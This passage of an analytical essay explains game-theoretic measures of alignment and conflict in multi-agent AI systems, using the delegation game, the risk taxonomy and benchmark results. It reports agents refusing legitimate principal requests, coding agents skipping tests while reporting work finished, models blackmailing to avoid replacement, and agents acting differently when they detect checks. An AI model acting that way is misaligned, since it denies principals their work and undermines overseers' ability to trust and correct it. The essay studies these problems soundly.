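Each player gets 1 or −1 depending only on its own choice, so neither affects the other's payoff. Yet the game divides into a shared part and an opposed part of equal size. The shared part alone is also a poor guide to behaviour, because each player gains only 1 by choosing well in it, compared with 2 in the full game.

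Candogan and colleagues divide a game into three parts instead. The *nonstrategic* part of a player's payoff depends only on what the others do, so it cannot affect the player's choice. In the *potential* part, one can assign each outcome a number that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice, so all the players behave as if they were trying to raise the same number. The *harmonic* part is the remainder, in which the players' incentives to change their choices lead from one outcome to another in a cycle.

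The two-route game has no harmonic part. We can assign 0 to both cars taking the beach road, 6 to the cars taking different roads, and 7 to both taking the motorway. If both cars start on the beach road, a car that switches to the motorway gains 6 for its passenger, and the other car then gains 1 for its own passenger by following. If the cars change routes one at a time, each for its passenger's benefit, they will always end up on the motorway together.

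In Schelling's first version of the train story, by contrast, either Holmes or Moriarty always wishes he had chosen the other station, so the process never settles. If the two have equal amounts at stake, this is a harmonic game. Candogan and colleagues show that harmonic games almost never have an equilibrium unless players randomise, but that it is always an equilibrium for every player to choose each of their options with equal probability.

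This makes the decomposition more useful for predicting whether agents that keep adjusting to one another will settle on stable behavior than for measuring agreement between their principals. Candogan and colleagues describe the harmonic part as representing conflicts of interest, but the prisoner's dilemma has no harmonic part either, and its potential is highest when both players defect.

The difference is easiest to see by comparing the padding game with two others:

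| Outcome | Padding game | Zero-sum game | Common-interest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent pads | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first pads | 4, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Only the second pads | 1, 4 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Both pad | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Correlation** | −0.8 | −1 | 1 |

In all three games an agent gains exactly 1 by padding, whatever the other agent does. The games therefore have the same equilibrium, the same potential part and no harmonic part. They differ only in the nonstrategic part, which is how each agent's choice affects the other company. Candogan and colleagues use the zero-sum game to show that such a game can be a potential game.

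They also prove that changing only the nonstrategic part of any game can make the equilibria in which players don't randomize coincide with the Pareto frontier. So the nonstrategic part can determine whether players are in a dilemma, even though it doesn't affect what they do.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, use four parts. With two players, one part of a player's payoff depends only on the other's choice and another only on the player's own choice. The other two parts are a common-interest game and a zero-sum game, with everything that depends on only one player's choice taken out. For either car in the two-route game, the result is:

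| Own road, other car's road | Other's choice alone | Own choice alone | Common interest | Zero-sum | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 2.5 | 1.75 | −1.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Motorway, beach road | 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 6 |
| Beach road, motorway | 2.5 | −1.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Beach road, beach road | 3 | −1.75 | −1.25 | 0 | 0 |

The cars end up together because the motorway's advantage outweighs their shared interest in spreading out. If one car is on the motorway, the other loses 2.5 in the common-interest part by joining it, because they no longer take different roads. But it gains 3.5 because the motorway is better in itself, for a net gain of 1.

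In the padding game, the common-interest and zero-sum parts are both zero, because padding always gains a player 1, whatever the other player does. A two-player game like this has the same incentives as some common-interest game and also as some zero-sum game, as the previous comparison showed. Hwang and Rey-Bellet list the prisoner's dilemma as an example, but by their own condition this is true only when the gain from defecting doesn't depend on what the other player does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other player defects, so a small common-interest part remains.

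The same ambiguity occurs in a standard model of competition between three firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and more output from any of them lowers the price for all. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that this game has the same incentives as both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. The loss that two firms cause each other depends only on how much those two produce, so adding the same loss to the third firm's payoff, or a gain twice as large, doesn't change what the third firm does. Adding the loss for every pair of firms makes all three firms' interests look identical, while adding the gain makes their payoffs sum to zero.

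### Changing the units

Multiplying all of one party's payoffs by a positive number leaves its preferences unchanged. A good measure of how far preferences agree should not change either, but several of these measures do. The table shows what happens in the two-route game if one doubles the first passenger's payoffs:

| Measure | Original game | First passenger's payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.15 | 0.15 |
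| Shared part's percentage of the variation | 57% | 56% |
| Price of anarchy | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Selfishness level | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Largest payoff in the harmonic part | 0 | 0.625 |

Doubling the payoffs makes the problem look worse by the price of anarchy but easier to solve by the selfishness level. The total is now highest, at 14, only when the first car takes the motorway and the second takes the beach road. If both take the motorway, the total is 9. More is lost in equilibrium than before, but the second car also needs less concern for the total to accept the beach road.

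Dividing payoffs into a shared part and an opposed part can suggest a conflict where none exists. Suppose two coding agents each get 1 if they choose the same file format and 0 otherwise. Doubling one agent's payoff to 2 changes the shared part to 1.5 and creates an opposed part of 0.5, although both agents still want the same thing. The shared part's percentage barely changes in this example.

Abdou and colleagues point out that the potential-harmonic decomposition has the same weakness. They take a game of pure conflict equivalent to the first train story, in which one player wins 1 and the other loses 1, and double one player's payoffs. The game then gains a potential part one third the size of its harmonic part. Listing the same option twice also changes the decomposition, as it does the correlation. They solve this by giving each player and each option a weight and adjusting the weights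 to cancel out such changes. They note that duplicate options do not affect Kalai and Kalai's division.

Another method is to put everyone's payoffs on the same scale before comparing them. Sourbut and colleagues do this by subtracting a reference value, such as the average, and dividing by the size of what remains. But this hides real differences in how much the parties care. If the first passenger is going to hospital and the second to lunch, the doubled payoffs may be the right ones.

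The coco value requires this choice because the passengers pay each other in a common currency. If the first passenger's payoffs are doubled, the coco value is 8.5 for that passenger and 5.5 for the other. The first car takes the motorway and its passenger pays 3.5 instead of 2. The larger payment makes sense if the first passenger would pay twice as much for the same journey, but not if the payoffs were just written on a different scale.

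### What one needs to know

The measures therefore differ in how much information they need about the principals:

| Measure | Must payoffs be comparable between principals? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Class of game | No | Each principal's ranking of the outcomes |
| Correlation | No | A weight for each outcome |
| Shared and opposed parts | Yes | A weight for each outcome, to compare their sizes |
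| Coco value | Yes | Binding agreements and a means of payment |
| Price of anarchy | Yes | A meaningful zero and the worst equilibrium |
| Selfishness level | Yes | What each party could gain by changing its choice |
| Potential-harmonic decomposition | Yes | Only each party's gains from changing its own choice |

Principals rarely state their payoffs in this form, so a designer usually has to estimate them. A designer who can observe what each party receives in a sample of outcomes, such as each company's profit after each round of orders, can calculate the correlation from that sample. Sourbut and colleagues tested this approach for their own measures of alignment, on randomly generated games with between ten and 10,000 outcomes. They found alignment much easier to estimate than the agents' capabilities, because assessing an agent's capabilities means comparing what it achieved with alternatives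 it may never have tried.

These tests used outcomes sampled from across the whole game, which is harder to arrange in practice. If both cars always take the motorway, the data contain only one outcome and no correlation can be calculated. If the cars sometimes take different roads but never both take the beach road, the correlation will be close to the misleading figure of −0.85.

Measuring how far interests agree is even harder if one can observe only the agents' choices. Choices reveal incentives, and the padding game has the same incentives as a game of common interest and a game of opposed interests. A purchasing agent that always pads its orders would do so in all three games, so no amount of data about its orders could show which one it was playing.

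To tell the games apart, one has to find out how each company's choices affect the other. One could ask each company how much better off it would be if the other stopped padding. The true answer is 2 in the padding game, 1 in the zero-sum game and −1 in the common-interest game. But a company may have a reason to exaggerate if it expects its answer to affect how the supplier treats its competitor, so profit records from periods when the competitor ordered differently would be better evidence.

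## How interests pass from principals to agents

A system of agents has two sets of payoffs, one for the principals and one for the agents that act for them. If these differ, classifying the system by interests can give one result for the principals and another for the agents.

Sourbut and colleagues show this with a second version of the two-route game, in which the passengers no longer value the routes as their cars do. Call the passengers Ana and Ben. In each pair of numbers below, the payoff of Ana or her car comes first:

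| Outcome | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars on the motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Only Ana's car on the motorway | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Only Ben's car on the motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both cars on the beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does best with the motorway to itself, so the cars are in conflict. Their passengers, Ana and Ben, both like it best when Ana takes the beach road and Ben has an empty motorway. The payoffs correlate at 0.15 for the cars and 0.5 for the passengers.

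Both cars take the motorway. This is on the Pareto frontier for the cars, because no other outcome is better for both. But Ana and Ben get only 2 and 3 when they could have had 4 and 6. The fault is that Ana's car has different payoffs from Ana. If each car adopted its passenger's payoffs, Ana's car could never do better than by taking the beach road, and Ben's could never do better than by taking the motorway. Someone who looked only at the cars would see a contest for the motorway and might suggest that they take turns.

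### The delegation game

Sourbut and colleagues call this kind of model a *delegation game*. It has one set of actions, which the agents choose from, and two sets of payoffs. The *agent game* combines the actions with the agents' own payoffs, and the *principal game* combines them with what each outcome is worth to the principals. In the basic model, each principal has exactly one agent and leaves every decision to it.

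Results can be poor because agents have the wrong goals or because they are bad at achieving their goals. Either problem can arise between an agent and its principal or among the agents, so Sourbut and colleagues define four measures.

The alignment formulas use the rescaling from the previous section. In the table, v stands for a party's payoffs u, minus a reference value c, divided by m, the size of what remains. The sign ‖ ‖ also stands for size:

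| Measure | What it captures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How far an agent wants what its principal wants | 1 − ½ ‖v(agent) − v(principal)‖ |
| Individual capability | How well an agent responds to what the others do | (achieved − worst) / (best − worst) |
| Collective alignment | How far the agents want the same things as one another | 1 − the average of ‖W − v(agent)‖, weighted by each agent's m |
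| Collective capability | How much of the loss from selfish choices the agents avoid | (w − w_ε) / (w\* − w₀) |

W represents an imaginary agent that cares only about the group. It equals the sum of u − c over all the agents, divided by the sum of their m values. In the last row, w is the lowest average payoff that the agents can be relied on to reach, w\* is the highest available, and w₀ is the average in the worst equilibrium. w_ε is the worst average the agents could settle on if each makes mistakes as large as its individual capability allows.

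Sourbut and colleagues' worked example uses the midpoint of each party's payoffs as the reference value and the largest number left after subtracting it as the size. Every midpoint is 3. In the order of the first table, the rescaled payoffs are 0, 1, −⅓ and −1 for Ana's car and −1, 0, 1 and 0 for Ana. The car's payoff differs most from Ana's, by 4/3, when only Ben's car is on the motorway. Subtracting half that difference from 1 gives Ana's car an individual alignment of one third. Ben's car has an individual alignment of five sixths. Collective alignment is one third for the cars and, by the same calculation, five eighths for the passengers.

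In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues measure size by the square root of the sum of squares and use the average as the reference value. Individual alignment then depends only on the correlation ρ between the agent's payoffs and the principal's, and equals 1 − ½√(2 − 2ρ). This gives 0.24 for Ana's car and 0.90 for Ben's. An agent scores 0.29 if its payoffs are uncorrelated with its principal's, so a score of 0.5 is better than chance.

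The capability measures depend on how the agents play. If both cars take the motorway, each has chosen its best response, so each has an individual capability of 1. Their collective capability is 0, because they do no better than the worst equilibrium. It would be 0.5 if they could reliably achieve a combined payoff of 7, halfway between the 6 they get in equilibrium and the maximum of 8. The measure is the same whether they get there through promises, messages, norms or institutions.

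### What the measures must satisfy

Sourbut and colleagues set five requirements for their measures:

1. The four measures are independent. If one fixes any three, there is still a game in which the fourth takes any chosen value from 0 to 1.
2. Individual alignment is 1 only if the two parties have identical preferences, and 0 only if their preferences are exactly opposite. Collective alignment is 1 only if all the parties have identical preferences.
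3. Fully capable agents achieve the highest average payoff for themselves. If they are also perfectly aligned with their principals, they achieve it for the principals too.
4. If collective alignment is perfect, everyone can have their favourite outcome at once.
5. Writing the same preferences in different units leaves the individual measures unchanged. The collective measures stay the same as long as the new units do not change which outcomes are better for the group.

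The simple measure of size in the worked example does not meet the second requirement, because preferences that are not exactly opposite can also score 0. The square-root measure avoids this problem.

The third requirement needs an extra condition. If Ana's payoffs in the original game are doubled, as in the previous section's hospital example, her car is still perfectly aligned with her. If the cars cooperate perfectly, they take different roads, and it makes no difference to them which one takes the motorway. But the passengers' total payoff is 14 if Ana's car takes it and 10 if Ben's does.

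Perfect alignment and capability therefore guarantee only that the result is on the principals' Pareto frontier. To guarantee the best total, the cars must also give the passengers the right relative weights. Each car could learn everything about its own passenger's preferences and still not know these weights.

### When aligned agents still do badly

Principals can lose much more if their agents are aligned and individually capable but cannot cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs run from 0 to 1. Mutual cooperation might give an average payoff of 0.99 and mutual defection 0.01, so the principals lose nearly all of the achievable payoff when both agents defect.

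This can happen even when interests are almost identical, as Sourbut and colleagues show with a version of the traveller's dilemma. In the usual form, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower of the two. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The players' payoffs never differ by more than 4, and both do very well if both say 100. But a player who expects the other to say 100 does slightly better with 99, which gives a payoff of 101. The other then does better with 98, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to say 2. As the number of options grows, collective alignment and the share of the possible payoff that the players lose both approach 1.

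This limits what any measure of common interest can predict. A high score means the principals could do well together, but a small incentive to undercut each other can still prevent them from doing so. Real players might well stop reasoning before they reach 2, in which case being less capable individually would help them.

Sourbut and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the principals lose compared with the best available outcome. One part of the limit grows as agents become less aligned with their principals, and another grows as agents make more mistakes or cooperate less well. A remainder accounts for agents that give the principals the wrong relative weights. Collective alignment limits a different gap, between the best available outcome and the ideal in which every principal gets their favourite outcome.

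### Tests on random games

To check these results, Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time, holding the other three at 0.9, and recorded the principals' average payoff in 25 games at each value. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment made more difference than capability, and Sourbut and colleagues think this is because coordinating is easy in such small games.

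Sourbut and colleagues repeated the test with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1. The overall pattern held, but the theoretical limits were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. All these tests left out random strategies. They check the mathematics more than they provide evidence about real agents, because the researchers built each game to have the chosen alignment and assumed the agents would play with the chosen capability.

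Sourbut and colleagues used 100 random games of various sizes in the estimation tests from the previous section, which showed that alignment was easier to estimate than capability. To estimate capability, they had to assume that no payoff was negative and that they could observe the agents acting both alone and together. They could then set an upper limit on collective capability by dividing the lowest average payoff observed when the agents acted together by the highest. For individual capability, they compared an agent's result with its best observed result when the others behaved in the same way.

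Both kinds of observation are necessary because an agent may be good at pursuing its own goals but poor at working with others, or the reverse. A company that has tested its purchasing agent only on its own doesn't know how well the agent will cooperate with other companies' agents.

### Vertical and horizontal coordination

The individual measures in the delegation game describe what Dafoe and colleagues call vertical coordination, between agent and principal, and the collective measures describe what they call horizontal coordination, between the different sides.

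Dafoe and colleagues treat successful alignment as an extreme case of a cooperation problem, because an aligned agent and its principal have purely common interests. They take the agents' preferences as given and leave alignment largely to others. They also argue that alignment research gives too little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment, which matter when there are several principals.

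Dividing the research this way makes sense, but a designer has to consider both relations. Ana and Ben's cars seemed to have a horizontal problem, but they needed only a vertical repair. A vertical repair would have achieved nothing in the original two-route game. Dafoe and colleagues expect cooperation to move increasingly from people to the machines that act for them, as when self-driving cars coordinate directly. Agents' preferences would then matter more, because the principals would have fewer chances to resolve conflicts themselves.

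### Counting principals

Another classification counts the parties. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, organise research directions by whether one or several human parties delegate to one or several AI systems:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human party** | Single/single, such as a personal email assistant | Single/multi, such as a company's five coding agents |
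| **Several human parties** | Multi/single, such as an assistant shared by an office | Multi/multi, such as five manufacturers' purchasing agents |

Classifying systems by the number of parties is easier than measuring interests, because one can usually count the parties without knowing their payoffs. It also helps identify tasks that arise only with certain numbers of people and systems. For example, several people who share one system have to decide whose instructions it follows, and one person with many systems has to keep track of them all.

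But separate principals can have identical interests. If each manufacturer in the padding game buys half of the other's shares, each receives half of the combined payoff. Neither then gains by padding, just as when one company owned both factories. The system is still multi/multi, because it still has two principals with two agents.

A single principal can also create a conflict between its agents. Suppose a company rewards its purchasing agent for low prices and its production agent for finishing on time. The purchasing agent prefers a cheap supplier that delivers late, and the production agent prefers an expensive one that delivers on time. They disagree because the company has given each agent a different part of its interests.

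### One agent for several users

In the basic delegation game, each principal has a separate agent. If two principals with different preferences share an agent, it cannot be perfectly aligned with both, because perfect alignment requires the agent to have the same preferences as its principal. The agent then has to decide how to handle the principals' conflict.

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the agent's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, subject to rules about whose instructions take precedence and who may see which information. They tested 26 language models in three kinds of simulated office situation.

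In one, users of different rank give the agent instructions, which may conflict. A chief executive might order a halt to development while an engineer asks for it to continue. Yang and colleagues measured how often a model resolved any conflict correctly and carried out the remaining instructions as specified. Nearly all models did worse when instructions conflicted:

| Model | Instructions compatible | Instructions in conflict |
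|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |

In another situation, the agent guards confidential data and has to answer authorised users while refusing others, some of whom lie about their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting the data but only 60.4 for helping people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but less secure. Its score for protecting the data fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have missed most of the problem. GLM-5.3 scored above 92 on both measures, which suggests that the two aims are compatible.

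The third situation was scheduling a meeting. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding in 80.1% of cases overall, 85.2% when users gave their full availability at the start and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it. These failures have more to do with gathering information than with conflicting interests, because the agent still has to ask who is free even though everyone may want the meeting to happen.

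These results show that models have more trouble with conflicting instructions, but they don't measure how well models would find a compromise, because the rules already determined who should prevail, usually by rank. Yang and colleagues leave the harder task of weighing users' preferences to future work. Language models also played the users in the privacy and scheduling tests, and scheduling success depended on which model played them.

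### An agent under pressure from the other side

An agent that negotiates for its principal also talks to the other party, but should serve only the principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car. The seller asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells the agent to keep this minimum secret. The buyer then asks for the lowest acceptable price, or offers $11,500 and threatens to leave. The agent might reveal the minimum, give in to the threat, or let slip that the seller is in a hurry.

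An agent could avoid all these mistakes by refusing every request, but it would then be useless to the seller. Li and Shi therefore included ordinary requests from the principal, such as summarising the principal's own notes, and counted refusing them as a failure. Their benchmark has 75 situations, and they compared 13 models on 36 of them. They ran each situation with three system prompts and repeated the whole test five times. Language models played the other party and judged whether the agent had failed its principal.

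Nine models failed in less than 20% of conversations, one failed in 46%, and three failed in between 54% and 75%. The worst three rarely leaked anything, but often refused legitimate requests:

| | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Nine best models | 14% | 12% |
| Three worst models | 67% | 3% |

Li and Shi tested the models they could from the better group on 24 new situations. These models refused less often, at 9%, but leaked more often, at 18%.

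Li and Shi also wrote a prompt with seven rules for staying loyal, such as treating the other party's claims of urgency as a negotiating tactic. In single runs, the prompt reduced Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44% to 76%. Some agents began to treat their own principal as the adversary. The prompt led to wrongful refusals in nine of 12 situations designed to test this. When Li and Shi labeled each message with who the agent was talking to, wrongful refusals fell to three.

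None of the prompts or training methods Li and Shi tried kept both leaks and refusals low, and they argue that this trade-off is structural. Their experiments support this for the methods they tested, but they covered only a few models and one benchmark. Li and Shi also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which they say reports that training an earlier model to resist adversarial agents contributed to dishonesty. Removing this training made the model more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating. This trade-off is related, but it involves honesty instead of refusals.

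The figures warrant caution. Human negotiators might apply pressure that a simulated one does not, and GPT-5-mini was both the main judge and one of the models tested. Li and Shi did check 60 clear-cut cases, and three judges agreed on all of them. They did not test whether the models that refused often would also do so in a conversation with only one person. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents for this kind of negotiation.

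An agent that tries to please everyone can make a conflict between principals look milder than it is. Within the range of prices that both sides would accept, every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses. If the seller's agent also values the buyer's satisfaction, it cares less about the price than the seller does. The two agents may then get along well because the seller's agent is failing the seller.

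### Agents with goals of their own

Agents can also be in conflict when their principals are not. Suppose two coding agents work for one company, and each can either test its module or report it as finished without testing. The company gets 4 if both test, 2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If the agents care only about the company's payoff, both test.

Now suppose that training has also given each agent a preference for finishing quickly, worth 3 whenever it skips the tests:

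| Outcome | Company | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the first skips | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the second skips | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Both skip | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the agents' payoffs is 1 higher than in the padding game, so both skip the tests, and the company gets nothing. These agents have a single principal, yet they face the same dilemma as two competing manufacturers. If finishing quickly were worth only 1, the agents' interests would still be mixed, but each would do better by testing.

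Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists' tools for managing employees apply to multi-agent systems. In their usual case, a supervising agent, which they treat as the principal, assigns work to other agents. The supervisor cannot see everything these agents know or do, because it may not have access to their reasoning and has limited room for their records. This does no harm as long as the agents share its goals and report truthfully. If their goals differ, the supervisor may get less than it wanted, a shortfall economists call *agency loss*.

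Rauba and colleagues distinguish two forms of the problem. In *hidden information*, an agent conceals its traits before it receives a task, for instance by appearing more trustworthy than it is. Screening can help with this. In *hidden action*, an agent that has received a task does something the supervisor cannot see, such as skipping the tests. Monitoring or rewards for good results can help here. In their example, a mine owner cannot see how hard an employee works. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for the employee and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

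This position paper has no experiments of its own. Its evidence that models acquire misaligned goals comes from other work, including simulations in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These results make misaligned goals plausible, but the tests mainly concerned a model deceiving people, and Rauba and colleagues describe the extension to supervising agents as forward-looking. It therefore remains unclear how often teams of agents working for one principal develop this problem.

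It is also uncertain how well incentives designed for employees would work on agents. In the coding example, the company could check some modules at random and, if an agent had skipped the tests, withhold whatever that agent values about finishing quickly. Skipping lowers each agent's payoff by 2 through the company's payoff and raises it by 3 if nobody checks, so checking more than a third of the modules would be enough. But this assumes that the agents cannot predict which modules the company will check. Rauba and colleagues cite evidence that models try to work out whether they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. An agent that could reliably tell which modules would be checked would run the tests only on those.

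## How a risk taxonomy derives failures from interests

The two coding agents that skip their tests face the same dilemma as the two purchasing agents that pad their orders, though the coding agents serve one company and the purchasing agents serve two. To predict what can go wrong, a designer must therefore consider the agents' objectives as well as the number of principals. Hammond and colleagues base their risk taxonomy on those objectives and on whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

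People usually want agents to cooperate when they share a task or a common resource. They want agents to compete in a market, or when developers train one AI system to find another's mistakes. In either case the agents' objectives may be the same, different but overlapping, or completely opposed, which gives six combinations:

| | Same objectives | Overlapping objectives | Opposed objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
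| **Cooperation wanted** | Miscoordination | Conflict | (left out) |
| **Competition wanted** | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion |

Hammond and colleagues leave out the combination of opposed objectives and desired cooperation because they equate opposed objectives with constant-sum games. In these games, the agents' payoffs always add up to the same total, so cooperation cannot produce a better joint result.

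This reasoning depends on the strict numerical definition. The two manufacturers who wanted the last shipment ranked the outcomes in opposite orders, but their payoffs total 10 if one company gets everything and 8 if they split it, so the game is not constant-sum. In this taxonomy, their objectives overlap, and splitting the shipment instead of tossing a coin for it would be a failure to cooperate.

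Collusion between agents with opposed objectives requires at least three agents, because two agents with exactly opposed payoffs cannot both gain by working together. In a poker game with three or more players, two can work together to gain at the expense of the rest.

The columns refer to the agents' objectives, which may differ from their principals' objectives. Hammond and colleagues set aside the problem of aligning an agent with its principal, since it also arises with a single AI system. The principals' interests therefore predict the type of failure only if each agent shares its principal's preferences. When both coding agents skip their tests, the result counts as conflict under the taxonomy, even though there is only one principal.

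### Miscoordination needs identical preferences

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with a clear common objective fail to achieve it together. The agents must have identical preferences over outcomes, not just symmetric ones. Two agents who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric preferences but want different outcomes, whereas teammates who win or lose the prize together want the same outcome.

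Agents with identical preferences agree on which outcome is best, so one can measure how far they fall short of it. If two coding agents both choose a file format worth 1 to each when a format worth 10 to each was available, they have miscoordinated by 9, even though their choices match.

People rarely share preferences this exactly. Two teammates may both want to win while each hopes to score the winning point. But a company can give several AI agents the same goal, so Hammond and colleagues expect common interests to arise mainly in single-principal systems. They also count agents as having common interests when their goals are almost the same, such as two self-driving cars for which avoiding a collision matters far more than getting slightly ahead.

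Treating principals' interests as shared because they are almost the same is risky. In the traveller's dilemma, the players' payoffs are always close, but each can gain a little by undercutting the other, and both end up badly off when they do. Better communication would not remove this incentive. Whether either player would gain by abandoning the best joint outcome matters more here than how similar their payoffs are.

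### Conflict without hostility

*Conflict* is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier. The term covers wars, lawsuits, overfishing, and races between governments to weaken their laws. Two purchasing agents that both pad their orders are in conflict even if neither knows that the other exists. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that "conflict" often has a narrower meaning, but they use it to distinguish these cases from miscoordination.

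The definition also excludes some of what people ordinarily call conflict. If only one company pads its order, the outcome is on the frontier, even though that company has taken advantage of the other. A successful threat may also just transfer value from the victim to whoever made it. Hammond and colleagues list extortion as a form of conflict, but it fits their definition only if someone carries out the threat or the parties waste resources making and resisting threats.

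The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary published with the taxonomy, describes conflict as a failure to cooperate "due to differing goals". The formal definition does not mention the cause. If a garbled message prevents two companies' agents from making a deal both would have accepted, the outcome is off the frontier and so counts as conflict, though the companies' differing goals had little to do with it.

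Whether an outcome is on the frontier also depends on what the parties can do. In the original two-route game, both cars take the motorway and each passenger gets 3. No other outcome is better for both, so 3 each is on the frontier and there is no conflict.

But if the passengers can toss a coin for the motorway, each has an equal chance of 6 or 2, an average of 4. Taking turns gives the same average over two days. If either arrangement is possible, 3 each is off the frontier, and the same congested motorway counts as conflict.

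The cars can do better than 3 each without a shared coin. If each independently takes the motorway with a probability of 80%, each passenger's expected payoff is 0.64 × 3 + 0.16 × 6 + 0.16 × 2 = 3.2. On any single trip, however, a car that is meant to take the beach road while the other takes the motorway can gain 1 by switching to the motorway. Deciding whether an outcome of 3 each counts as conflict therefore requires knowing both the parties' payoffs and which agreements they can make and keep.

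Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) uses the broader term "cooperation failures" for potentially catastrophic losses from destructive conflict, coercion and long-lasting social dilemmas. Its definition of a two-player social dilemma is narrower than the taxonomy's definition of conflict. This definition requires mutual cooperation to be better than mutual defection, better than cooperating alone, and better on average than a coin toss over who cooperates and who defects. Players must also have at least one motive for defecting, greed or fear.

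The padding game meets all these conditions. The two-route game does not, whichever road counts as cooperation. If cooperation means the beach road, mutual cooperation gives each passenger 0, less than the 3 each gets from mutual defection. If it means the motorway, mutual cooperation gives a total of 6, less than the 8 available when the cars take different roads. Failing to take turns can therefore be conflict without being a social dilemma.

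### Why a possible failure happens

Partly opposed interests make conflict possible, but they do not explain why the parties fail to settle. Clifton draws on the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations of why rational states go to war. The states may be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement, they may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over.

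Following the political scientist Robert Powell, Clifton doubts that indivisible stakes explain war. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 10 to each, one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 2 by fighting. War is then worth 6 − 2 = 4 to the stronger country and 4 − 2 = 2 to the weaker. If both trusted a simulation that gave the same odds, they could let it draw a winner instead. That would be worth 6 to the stronger country and 4 to the weaker, because they would avoid the losses from fighting. The remaining explanations for war are that the countries disagree about the odds or do not trust each other to accept the result.

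Hammond and colleagues include both problems in a list of seven *risk factors*, or mechanisms that can lead to the failures in the grid. They consider these factors largely independent of the agents' incentives because the same mechanism can operate whatever the agents want. The examples below apply each factor to the five coding agents and the five purchasing agents:

| Risk factor | Meaning | Coding agents | Purchasing agents |
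|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | One renames a file without telling the rest | Each hides how many parts it needs |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their links greatly change the group's behaviour | One faulty report misleads every agent that uses it | A rumour of a shortage spreads from one buyer to all |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour undesirable traits | The company keeps agents that close the most tasks, finished or not | Manufacturers keep agents that obtain the most parts |
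| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Two agents keep undoing each other's changes | Each pads more because the others did |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make harmful ones | One repeats another's tests because it doubts the results | None can bind itself to order honestly |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | Harmless pieces of code combine into a harmful program | Buyers that are each too small to matter control the market together |
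| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new openings for attackers | A malicious instruction spreads from one agent's files to the others | An outsider poses as a buyer |

Commitment is the risk factor that fits the claim of independence least well. Agents with identical preferences may doubt each other's competence, but they have no reason to break a promise. Hammond and colleagues label 13 case studies with the failures and risk factors that each illustrates. All three cases that involve commitment and trust also involve conflict, while selection pressures appear alongside miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

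Five of the 13 cases have no label for miscoordination, conflict or collusion. One of them is the 2010 Flash Crash in American financial markets, which illustrates network effects and destabilising dynamics. Hammond and colleagues accept that some failures come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than the competent pursuit of their objectives. Classifying by interests does little to help predict these failures.

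### What greater capability might change

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improve. Agents with a common goal mainly need to exchange the right information. For example, one can announce what it will do so the others can adjust. Better communication and better predictions of each other's behaviour should help, except when decisions must be made too quickly for discussion or the information has to stay private.

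They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents' objectives themselves work against the desired outcome. A capable automated assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Few people would make that many calls. Negotiations between highly capable agents can also break down, because each has a reason to hide what it would accept and to risk asking for too much.

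The prediction about conflict is the less certain one. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could also find compromises that people overlook, monitor agreements and act as mediators. The outcome depends largely on which capabilities improve. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, agents with greater individual capability will undercut each other more reliably in the traveller's dilemma, while agents with greater collective capability could take turns on the motorway. General progress may improve both kinds of capability, and it is unclear which will improve faster.

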